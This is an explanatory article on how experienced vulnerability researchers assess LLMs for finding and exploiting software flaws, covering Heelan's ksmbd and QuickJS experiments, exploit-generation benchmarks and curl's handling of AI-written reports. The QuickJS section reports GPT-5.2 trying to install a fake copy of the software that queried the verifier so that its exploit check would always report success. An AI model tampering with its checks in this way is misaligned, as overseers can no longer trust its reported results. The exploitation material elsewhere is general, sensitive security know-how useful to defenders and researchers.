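# How working vulnerability researchers judge LLMs for finding and exploiting bugs

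## What vulnerability research involves and who is judging

Vulnerability researchers find security flaws in software and work out what an attacker could do with them. Some work for software companies, security firms or governments. Others work independently, sometimes through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write code, and researchers have been trying them on this work since GPT-4 appeared in 2023.

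Three people with long experience of security flaws have published detailed judgements of how well LLMs find and exploit them. Sean Heelan finds and exploits flaws. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, and receives reports of flaws in it. Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, has worked since at least 2000 on exploitation and on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form.

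### Bug, vulnerability, exploit

A bug is any defect in a program, whether or not it matters for security. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do something the program should not allow. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to reach an attacker's goal.

A shop's hypothetical photo-printing program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for each picture's caption and copies in the caption from the picture file without checking its length. The missing check is a bug. If only the shop's owner can write captions, on the shop's own computer, it is not a vulnerability, because anyone able to trigger it already controls the machine. It becomes a vulnerability once customers can upload pictures over the web, because a stranger can then write past the end of the 64 bytes. A file with a 5,000-byte caption that crashes the program is a proof of concept, which is a small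 input or program that shows a reported flaw is real. If the byte just after the caption's 64 bytes records whether the uploader is an administrator, a file with a 65-byte caption whose last byte sets that record to "yes" is an exploit, because it lets the stranger see every customer's orders.

The shop could make the bug harder to exploit without finding it, using a built-in protection called a mitigation. For example, its compiler could place a secret value between the caption and the administrator record and add a check that halts the program if that value changes. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the program's maintainers don't know about it and therefore have no fix.

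Much of the published work on LLMs concerns a less visible memory error, the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. By then the program may have reassigned that memory to another task. An attacker who controls what the new task writes there also controls what the original task reads.

### From a target to a fix

A researcher first chooses a target, usually code that strangers can reach and many machines run. Neglected code is attractive too. Antonio Morales, who wrote GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that still ships by default with Ubuntu's document viewer and handles a document format popular around 2000.

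The researcher then looks for a suspicious place, such as a length that nothing checks, or an object that one part of the program releases while another may still hold it. Next, the researcher has to confirm that an attacker can reach that place. In the photo shop, this means showing that a caption from an upload reaches the faulty copy and that no earlier step cuts it short. A researcher who skips this risks a false positive, a reported flaw that does not exist.

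Severity depends on what the attacker needs and what the attacker gains. The maintainers of curl use four levels. "Low" covers problems that are very hard or unlikely to trigger, and "critical" covers those that let an attacker without an account remotely take over a commonly configured system. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) counted only two flaws rated above medium among about eighty confirmed in some five years.

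The curl maintainers also publish a list of problems that they do not regard as vulnerabilities. If a malicious server can make curl crash but do nothing worse, they will probably treat the crash as an ordinary bug, because such a server can already cause trouble by stalling. The list includes small memory leaks and most failures that occur only when a programmer uses curl's library in a way that contradicts its documentation. A reporter can therefore send in a real defect, with a working proof of concept, without having found a vulnerability. Anyone counting "valid" reports has to know whether the count includes all real defects or only vulnerabilities.

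Some researchers go on to write an exploit. Maintainers can usually fix a flaw without one, so a proof of concept is often enough. An exploit helps settle doubts about how severe the flaw is. Attackers also need exploits, as do firms that test defences by attacking them.

The report normally goes to the maintainers privately, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before users have a fix. The maintainers then triage it, deciding whether the problem is real, whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. In September 2025, Stenberg said this takes curl's team from hours to several days and usually involves several people. The team members dismiss most reports, move some to the public tracker as plain bugs, and accept a small fraction. For each accepted report, they develop a patch and write an advisory identifying the exact change that introduced the mistake. They also assign a CVE,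 a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and publish everything the day they release the fix.

Two parts of that procedure have since changed. Reporters used to be able to claim a bounty from an outside fund, but curl now offers no bounty. The maintainers now ask people to report low- and medium-severity problems publicly from the start, and keep only high- and critical-severity ones private until a release is ready.

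### What the older tools do

Researchers automated parts of this work long before LLMs. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on altered inputs and watches for crashes. Most current fuzzers record which jumps between blocks of code each input causes, keep the inputs that cause new jumps, and alter those further. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes fuzzing as free of false positives, since every crash comes with the input that caused it, though fuzzing can be very inefficient. Crashes still need triage to determine whether they matter.

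Fuzzing also misses many flaws. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, and GitHub's article describes flaws it missed for years. GStreamer, a media library, had been in the service for seven years when Morales found 29 new vulnerabilities in it; the fuzzers were reaching only about 19% of its code. Even when a fuzzer reaches the flawed code, it may not trigger the flaw. In one constructed example, a function divides by zero only when a length field equals exactly 4,312, and a fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without hitting the value. Flaws that need very large inputs or take a long time to trigger are even harder to find, because fuzzers cap input size and typically allow each run a few milliseconds. One flaw in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes, and the proof of concept for a use-after-free in Poppler, a PDF library,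 took twelve hours to run.

Static analysis examines code without running it, often by applying rules, such as one that flags every copy whose length comes from outside the program. It works well on large programs, but it misses mistakes that its rules don't describe and tends to flag too much. In the photo shop, that rule would flag the caption copy whether strangers could upload pictures or only the owner could write captions.

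Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of actual values. The caption's length becomes *n*, and the tool records the condition on *n* at each branch. A solver then looks for a value that satisfies all the conditions on a path and breaks a stated rule. If captions must fit in 64 bytes, it might return *n* = 65. The number of paths grows quickly, and thirty independent yes-or-no branches make more than a billion. Researchers call this path explosion, and *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) gives it as the method's main weakness.

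Symbolic execution also stops where the program calls something the tool cannot follow, such as a database. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) tested a symbolic execution tool on 5,406 functions from 11 Python web applications. The tool alone could run 4.5% of them, but it could run 81% after an LLM had written a model of each application's database and framework. The bugs the tool found were mostly crashes on odd inputs such as empty strings, whereas an LLM reading the same code mostly found places where the program gives a wrong answer. The two methods therefore partly complement each other, and a comparison that treats an LLM as a better fuzzer or a better static analyser will miss some of what it does.

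### Three ways of using an LLM

The simplest way to use an LLM to find bugs is with a single prompt. A person selects some code, gives it to the model with instructions, and reads the answer, as Heelan did in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* with OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025. The model doesn't run anything, so its answer is an untested claim that a human has to check. The person has also already done part of the search by selecting the code. Careless use of this method is one source of AI slop, meaning AI-written reports that sound plausible but describe flaws that don't exist.

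An agent is an LLM that works in a loop with tools, such as a debugger or a shell, and sees the results of its actions. It can compile the program, try an input, look at the crash and try again. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 post on security researcher Mathias Payer's website, describes a typical four-step process. One agent goes through the code file by file and writes rough notes on hundreds of suspected bugs, much as a static analyser would. A second looks for a path to each suspected bug, which is roughly what symbolic execution does. A third varies the input until something crashes, as a fuzzer does, and the last step turns the crash into an exploit that gets past the mitigations.

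Agents do best when they have a verifier, an automatic check of whether a proposed result works. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), says the verifier should also be accurate and fast. Exploits are unusually easy to check this way. If a program with no built-in way to open a network connection opens one after running the agent's input, the exploit works. Heelan used this kind of check in his experiments on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. There is no equally clear test for whether curl's maintainers will regard a crash as a vulnerability.

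The third way is a scanning service, which searches many projects and sends its findings to their maintainers. OSS-Fuzz did this with fuzzers before anyone did it with LLMs. Google's Big Sleep uses LLM agents and, according to *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), looks for variants of known flaws in projects including the database SQLite and the browser Chromium. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that combines LLM agents with fuzzing and ran on 19 open-source projects. The paper reports how many of the system's findings maintainers confirmed and how many they fixed. A scanning service usually uses agents too, but it differs in who checks the findings, because maintainers must check whatever the operator does not filter out.

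### Heelan, Stenberg and Dullien

Heelan's *About Me* says he began working on automatic exploit generation, the attempt to have software produce a working exploit without human help, in 2008, well before LLMs, with a master's thesis. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) places the resulting 2009 technique among the field's first, two years ahead of the first end-to-end system. He then spent three years at the security company Immunity as a vulnerability researcher and exploit developer. His Oxford doctoral thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*, deals with the same class of program as QuickJS. He has worked independently since 2023 and now works on automating this work with LLMs. He judges the models as an operator who picks the target, builds the tools, pays for the runs and can tell a good exploit from a bad one. He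 also picks problems close to his own expertise, which makes his readings of the output more reliable but his targets less typical.

Stenberg judges other people's findings and is not a vulnerability researcher himself. He works for wolfSSL and, according to FOSDEM's conference biography *Daniel Stenberg*, founded curl and has led it since 1998. In September 2025 he was one of seven people on curl's security team. In that role he sees what LLM users choose to send, including a flood of AI-written reports, but little of what they try and discard. Outsiders can check many of his judgements, because curl publishes every vulnerability report after handling it, valid or not.

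Dullien trained as a mathematician. According to his website, he started the company zynamics in 2004, sold it to Google in 2011, and was a researcher in Project Zero, Google's vulnerability-hunting team, from 2016 to 2018. Zynamics made BinDiff, a tool that compares compiled programs. His best-known theoretical paper treats exploitation as steering a program after a bug has pushed it into states its designers never intended. He was already sceptical about automation in 2011, when he gave a keynote criticising academic papers on automatic exploit generation for assuming that a solver could always drive a program down a chosen path. A program's state depends on what has already happened to it, and that state may rule the path out. Dullien had made the same assumption until 2006, when he ran into the problem in practice.

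However, he is not a detached observer of LLMs, because he is one of five co-authors of Evron, Cuthbert and colleagues' *RAPTOR*, a security-research framework built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He and Heelan also co-founded Optimyze, a company that made software for measuring where programs spend their computing time, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

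An experiment such as Heelan's can show that a named model did a particular task under conditions that others can repeat and, with enough runs, how often it succeeds. It does not show how the same model would do on larger software, a caveat Heelan himself makes about QuickJS. A project's records cover the reports people sent, including bad ones, but they come from one program, may not reveal which model or method produced a report, and contain nothing about flaws that nobody reported. An expert can identify which steps should resist automation, and explain why, but this is a forecast until someone tests it.

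## Heelan's experiments on finding and exploiting flaws

Heelan has published two experiments in which he gave models the same task many times and counted the results. In May 2025 he tested whether a model could find a flaw by reading code, and in January 2026 he tested whether agents could turn a flaw into working exploits. The models in the earlier test are now several generations old, so its success rates are out of date, but the arithmetic behind them still applies to anyone who runs a model repeatedly and reads the output.

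### Finding a flaw by reading code

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand, partly as a break from building LLM tools. ksmbd is a file server in the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. When OpenAI released o3, he tested it on one of the flaws he had already found in ksmbd.

That flaw, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free in the code that handles logins through Kerberos, an authentication system. When a logged-in client tries to log in again, ksmbd frees its record of the session's user. This is safe only if the next function supplies a new record or nothing touches the old one after a failed login, and an attacker can break both conditions. Heelan considered the flaw moderately hard. He could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes, but finding it required connecting three separate behaviours.

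In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform as part of an automatic flaw-finding system, so he selected the code by a rule that a program could follow. He took the function that handles login requests and the functions it calls, down to three levels of calls. He added the code that receives a message, chooses a handler for it and closes the connection. The total was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. He stopped at three levels because he knew that was deep enough to include everything relevant to the flaw, which a real system would not know in advance.

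In the prompt, Heelan asked o3 to look specifically for use-after-free flaws. He explained what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and urged the model to report nothing rather than report a false positive. He had not tested whether any of this helped, and compared it to saying a prayer. He then sent the same request 100 times, giving o3 no tools.

o3 found the flaw in 8 runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan read this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to put down to luck. For o3 he also gives 66 runs that found no bug and 28 false positives, which makes 102 results from 100 runs. Some runs may have produced more than one report, though he doesn't say so.

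### The flaw he had not known about

Heelan next gave o3 the handlers for every SMB command at once, about 12,000 lines, and again ran it 100 times. It found the Kerberos flaw only once. Among the other reports, however, he came across a flaw that was new to him, now CVE-2025-37899. It depends on two connections sharing one session:

1. A client logs in over connection A. ksmbd creates a session, which points to a record of the user.
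2. The client opens connection B and binds it to the same session, as newer versions of SMB allow.
3. Over B, the client sends a request, such as a write to a file. The kernel thread handling it registers that it is using the session, but not that it is using the user record.
4. Over A, the client logs off. A second thread waits for A's own requests to finish, ignores B's, and releases the user record.
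5. The first thread, still busy with B's request, looks up the user and reads memory that the kernel may have reassigned.
6. The second thread clears the pointer to the record. If the first thread looks only now, it finds an empty pointer, and the result is a crash.

The kernel's developers fixed the flaw, and NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) describes the same conflict between connections. o3's report also included the claim that an attacker could use the flaw to run code in the kernel, but Heelan's post includes no exploit that would test this.

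The last two steps also exposed a mistake by Heelan. To fix the Kerberos flaw, he had proposed clearing the pointer straight after releasing the record. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because session binding lets another connection use the record in the short gap between the two actions. Heelan had exploited session binding in an earlier ksmbd flaw but had not thought of it here. When he went back through o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and explained in others why clearing the pointer was not enough. He wrote that in theory he would have produced a better fix with o3 than without it, but he doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the problem.

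### How many runs, and how much reading

If each run finds a flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At o3's 8% rate, 36 runs give just over a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They should produce about three hits and ten false positives, which would take perhaps an afternoon to read. At the 1% rate on the larger input, a 95% chance takes 299 runs.

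Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. That figure cannot come from the smaller input, which produced 8 hits and 28 false positives, a ratio of 1 to 3.5. He gives no count of false positives for the larger input, but at 1 to 50, its one hit per 100 runs would mean about 50 false positives. If so, false positives rose from 28 to about 50 while hits fell from 8 to 1, so the ratio worsened mainly because the model found the flaw less often. At that rate, 299 runs would produce about 150 false reports for the sender or the project's maintainers to reject.

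These figures are rough. Eight hits in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and the 1% rate is even less certain because it rests on a single hit. The calculation also applies only to flaws the model has some chance of finding.

A reader objected under the post that LLMs neither understand code nor reason about it. The reader added that the new flaw was unsurprising because it resembled the benchmark, and that Heelan had discovered it himself while going through the model's wrong answers. Heelan replied that he was not claiming that LLMs think like humans. He would use "solved" in the same sense for a fuzzer, and he found it more useful to treat an LLM as something like a fuzzer and sample it repeatedly. He said it does not matter that 99% of the output is nonsense if there is a way to check it.

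The reader was right that the flaws are similar. Both are use-after-frees of the same user record, and the prompt had asked for use-after-frees, so the experiment shows little about how o3 would do on other kinds of flaw. The find may still have been valuable, since Heelan had audited this code and missed the flaw. His reply about filtering was weaker when he made it in May 2025, because he was doing the filtering himself.

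Later work supports Heelan where software can check the results. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), false positives made its early LLM audits impractical to scale until agents could write and run test cases and discard whatever did not reproduce. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 and that all were real. They credit a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs. They acknowledge that this near-perfect check does not work for logic flaws, such as a login that lets the wrong person in, because those flaws cause no memory errors.

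### Writing exploits for QuickJS

For the January 2026 experiment, Heelan built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit a use-after-free in QuickJS, an interpreter of about 74,000 lines. Another of his Opus 4.5 agents had found the flaw. Since it was a zero-day, the models could not have memorised an exploit for it. Each agent received a report of the flaw, a proof of concept and ordinary debugging tools, but no advice on how to write exploits or get past particular mitigations.

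Heelan varied the mitigations and the goal. His technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, lists seven configurations, although his blog post gives six. Every configuration randomises where the program's parts sit in memory and prevents the program from running data as code.

| Goal | Further protections or restrictions | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a command shell | Part of the program's table of function addresses is read-only | Solved | Solved |
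| Start a command shell | The whole table is read-only | Solved | Solved |
| Start a command shell | As above, plus checks on where indirect function calls lead | Solved | Solved |
| Start a command shell | As above, plus a protected copy of return addresses | Solved | Solved |
| Write a given text to a file | As above, plus a sandbox; QuickJS's own file functions removed | Not run | Solved |
| Connect to a server and save a file it sends | Whole table read-only, plus a sandbox | Solved | Solved |
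| Connect to a server and save a file it sends | As above, with no memory positions written into the exploit in advance | Failed | Solved |

The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. Heelan writes that Opus 4.5 solved all but two scenarios, and heise online's *AI and Security* repeated this, but he never gave Opus one of the two. He had seen it struggle with similar problems and chose to spend the money on GPT-5.2. Opus failed the other scenario in all ten runs. An agent with a 20% chance of success per run would fail ten in a row about one time in nine, and Heelan says ten runs are too few to rank the models.

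Each agent could normally use up to 30 million tokens, which for Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Most tasks took less than an hour. For the file-writing task with every protection enabled, Heelan raised the limit to 60 million, and GPT-5.2 succeeded after 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but he had four agents working in parallel, so the total was nearer $150. He stopped this task and both server tasks as soon as one of a model's agents succeeded, so the results show that an agent could find a solution but not how often one would.

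The automatic checks also needed protection from tampering. For the last task in the table, the verifier used Opus 4.5 to check whether an exploit contained fixed memory positions. In one run, Heelan caught GPT-5.2 trying to install a fake copy of the software that queried Opus 4.5, so that the answer would always be "success".

Heelan attached two caveats to his results. First, QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. In January, this limited what anyone could conclude from the experiments. Second, the agents did not discover a new way to defeat any mitigation in general. They used known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do, although he had never seen GPT-5.2's approach to the hardest task written down. This caveat matters less, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works.

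### Results on harder targets

Heelan therefore asked AI companies and government AI security institutes to test models on zero-days in hard targets and publish the results. He wanted them to report how many bill在 tokens they had used on the Linux kernel and Firefox, and how many exploits the models had produced. He wrote that finding zero exploits would be informative as long as the number of tokens was very large.

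Anthropic came close to this in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it initially gave only to selected organisations. Carlini and colleagues ran the model over the Linux kernel several thousand times. It found flaws that a remote attacker could trigger but exploited none of them, which they attribute to the kernel's layered defences. Heelan therefore got a result of zero for remote attacks, with the effort measured in scans instead of tokens. The model also produced nearly a dozen exploits that chain two to four flaws and give an ordinary user of a machine complete control over it. Most of the flaws had no fix yet, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details but published digital fingerprints that will let outsiders check the documents later.

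Their best-known figure concerns Firefox and needs careful interpretation. In March, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Opus 4.6 turned these into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. According to *Firefox 147*, a third-party summary of the test, the test supplies 50 categories of crash and runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox. An attacker using such an exploit on a real browser would still have to escape the sandbox.

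Two benchmarks from May show how much the protections matter. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and allowed two hours per flaw. The flaws came from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. *ExploitGym* first ran the tasks with the main protections off, then repeated every successful task with them on. The table gives the successes with protections off and on.

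| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models, which had solved between 4 and 15 tasks, solved none with mitigations on. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the totals can't be converted into a percentage of what was possible. The count also excludes 69 cases in which Mythos Preview reached the goal through a flaw other than the one it was given.

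Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, left V8's normal defences on and gave the models the fix for each of 41 flaws instead of an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the flaws to run its own code. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, for one flaw and with OpenAI's own agent software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, raise the Mythos figure to 21 by adding runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going. They compare this kind of success to taking over a browser tab, which falls short of taking over the computer.

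Patches alone can be enough for a model to build exploits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built 8 working exploits from them. It also used 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, to build 8 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the system.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the V8 benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. While working on these, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. In separate tests led by experts, it built a chain of exploits that started with a browser opening a file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. This is the kind of target Heelan had asked about, but OpenAI did not say which browser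 it was or how many tokens or attempts the chain took. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on current commercial products with no planted flaw, Astra improved at the three lower levels of difficulty but solved nothing at the highest, "Elite".

Hacktron, a security firm, came closest to the sentence Heelan wanted to read. Its *Security research & insights* describes a test in which three model configurations tried to write a Chrome exploit, using 2.096 billion tokens. Only GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed the chain. In an earlier attempt, described in Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, a person repeatedly stopped sessions that were making no progress and directed the model to better targets, but supplied no exploitation knowledge. Heelan's QuickJS agents had not needed such steering.

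In the QuickJS experiment, Heelan found that spending more kept producing solutions to harder tasks until his budget ran out, which is part of why he forecasts that tokens will limit attackers. Whether extra spending keeps helping depends on the model and the task. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes.

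More attempts don't always help either. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 five attempts at each task, which was to build a single component of a kernel exploit from a proof of concept. On Linux, it succeeded in 41% of attempts on average and solved 21 of 25 tasks at least once. On Windows, it succeeded in 24% of attempts on average but solved only 7 of 20 tasks. If the Windows tasks had been equally difficult, it should have solved about 15, but it kept succeeding on the same few.

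## What curl's maintainers recorded from 2024 to 2026

In May 2025, the month Heelan described o3's find in the Linux kernel, Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. Ars Technica quoted him in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities* (2025). Eighteen months later, he wrote in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year. It had published nine in all of 2025.

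### A crash in a function that did not exist

On 4 May 2025, someone using the name evilginx sent curl a report called *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* through HackerOne, the platform where curl received its reports. HTTP/3 is a version of the web's transfer protocol that carries several streams of data over one connection. The reporter claimed that a malicious server could make streams 3 and 7 depend on each other, and that this loop would corrupt curl's memory and perhaps let the server run code on the victim's computer.

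The report looked thorough. It included a patch to turn an ordinary server program into a malicious one, a script to launch the attack, and output from a debugger (a tool that shows a program's state when it crashes). In that output, curl crashes in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and part of the processor's state contains only the code for the letter A, which the malicious server sends in bulk. If the output were real, it would be good evidence that the server controlled some of curl's memory.

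However, ngtcp2, a library that curl can use for HTTP/3, has no function of that name, so no debugger could have stopped there. The debugger session, under the heading "Expected Output", was invented. The server patch couldn't be applied with git, as instructed, because its header specifies nine new lines but only five follow.

An LLM can write a report like this in a minute or two. A maintainer has to look up the function, try the patch and often question the reporter, who can paste the questions into the same LLM. Harry Sintonen analysed the report on Mastodon and said it looks convincing at a glance, especially to a non-expert, but is vague about how to reproduce the crash. He added that some projects apparently pay for such reports.

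In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that three or four of the security team's seven members each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. The project had just received eight bad reports in a week, and some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

### Bans, ridicule and the end of the bounty

Stenberg first tried to discourage the people sending slop. From May 2025 he asked reporters whether they had used AI if he suspected it, and banned anyone whose report turned out to be slop. He also ridiculed them in public and kept a list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (2025), which had 36 entries by late November.

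None of this hurt a newcomer much. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but someone with a new account has no reputation to lose, and a banned user can open another account. Stenberg also thought many of these reporters believed they were helping, in which case they would not have expected a ban.

Removing the code that attracted false reports also seemed unlikely to stop them. Five of the 36 titles on the list mention `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. In late 2025, curl's developers replaced it with a function that does the check itself, mainly because later edits by other people can separate a check from the copy it protects. In *no strcpy either* (2025), Stenberg predicted that chatbots would generate false reports about something else instead.

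Obvious slop accounted for only part of the fall in curl's share of genuine reports. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 9 May 2025 that curl had received 32 reports so far that year, of which two were genuine and six were slop. Excluding the slop, 2 in 26 were genuine, or about 8%, compared with 15% or more in earlier years. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, but he could not show it. He also complained that people exaggerated their findings and argued over them but rarely helped with a fix.

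He considered charging a fee for each report, but international payments and refunds would have added work, and a fee might have kept out people with real findings. Instead, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Since April 2019, the bounty had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. HackerOne's figures showed that curl's report volume rose sharply over the preceding year, while Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, saw no meaningful increase, so money does not fully explain curl's rise.

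### Useful AI reports in the same months

By then, curl was also receiving good reports from people using AI. The first arrived on 11 August 2025, when Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw that became CVE-2025-9086. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE reported a vulnerability the same month. By the time Stenberg wrote *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Rogers and Fort had together sent more than 400 suspected problems. Rogers's first list led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg dismissed many of the other items as too minor, but found few that were completely false.

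This surprised him, because the project already ran several static analysers and fuzzers continuously. The new tools could check code without compiling it. This was an advantage because developers can build curl in many combinations for different systems and libraries, and a conventional analyser checks only the combination it compiles.

The new tools also checked the code against information outside it, such as protocol rules. One tool found that curl's code for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, did not double every byte with the value 255 in certain messages. Telnet requires the doubling because a single 255 marks the start of a command, but a reader who doesn't know the protocol would see nothing wrong in the C code.

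curl continued to receive both slop and good reports. In the second week of December 2025, it received six reports, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real vulnerability. All three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 13 December. The quality of a report depended largely on how people used the tools and whether someone competent checked the output before sending it.

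### From slop to "high-quality chaos"

When the bounty ended, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It moved back on 1 March, partly because GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving substantially fewer reports since the bounty ended, and wondered whether returning to HackerOne would bring the slop back.

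Reports returned, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026), Stenberg put the rate of reports at about double that of 2025. About 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, up from below 5%, and many more than before described real bugs. Together, these increases imply about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

When asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", although curl had in fact just stopped paying for reports. Ending the bounty gave people less reason to send junk, which could account for some of the improvement in quality. But it cannot explain why volume doubled compared with a year when curl still paid, so better tools are the more likely cause of most of the change.

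The number of CVEs per release then rose unevenly. The March figure below is derived from the running totals that Stenberg publishes with each release.

| curl release | Month in 2026 | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | January | 6 |
| 8.19.0 | March | 4 |
| 8.20.0 | April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | September | 10 |
| 8.23.0 | October | 22 |

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg suggested using the average age of newly found vulnerabilities to tell whether the tools were running out of bugs to find. Once the tools have found nearly all the old vulnerabilities, new reports should concern only new code, so the average age should fall towards zero. In April it had not begun to fall. The June release fixed a flaw that had been in curl for 25 years, according to Paganini's *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (2026).

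### One finding from Mythos

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted, but the access never came through, and eventually someone who had access scanned curl for him. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false positives.

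In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. He still called AI analysers in general significantly better than any traditional ones.

The comparison put Mythos at a disadvantage, as Stenberg partly acknowledged, because earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. It was also a single scan, in which the model checked possible flaws by rereading the code. The scan tested only whether Mythos could find flaws, but the model's clearest advantage over Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox tests was in exploiting them. Stenberg's verdict is good evidence that Mythos did not transform the search for flaws in curl in May 2026, but it is little evidence of how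 dangerous the model would be to software with exploitable flaws.

### What other tools found afterwards

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs in the September release. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), Fort presents this as a six-to-zero victory for specialised systems over the big AI laboratories.

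This is a vendor's account of its own product. The dates and CVEs are public, but AISLE chose when to run the comparison, and Fort does not say how much computing each system used or what happened to the other 23 reports. Stenberg's post, *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), is better evidence. By 14 October he credited AISLE with 35 published curl CVEs, more than any other group or individual. He also credited the company's skilled staff, so these results do not measure what its software can do alone.

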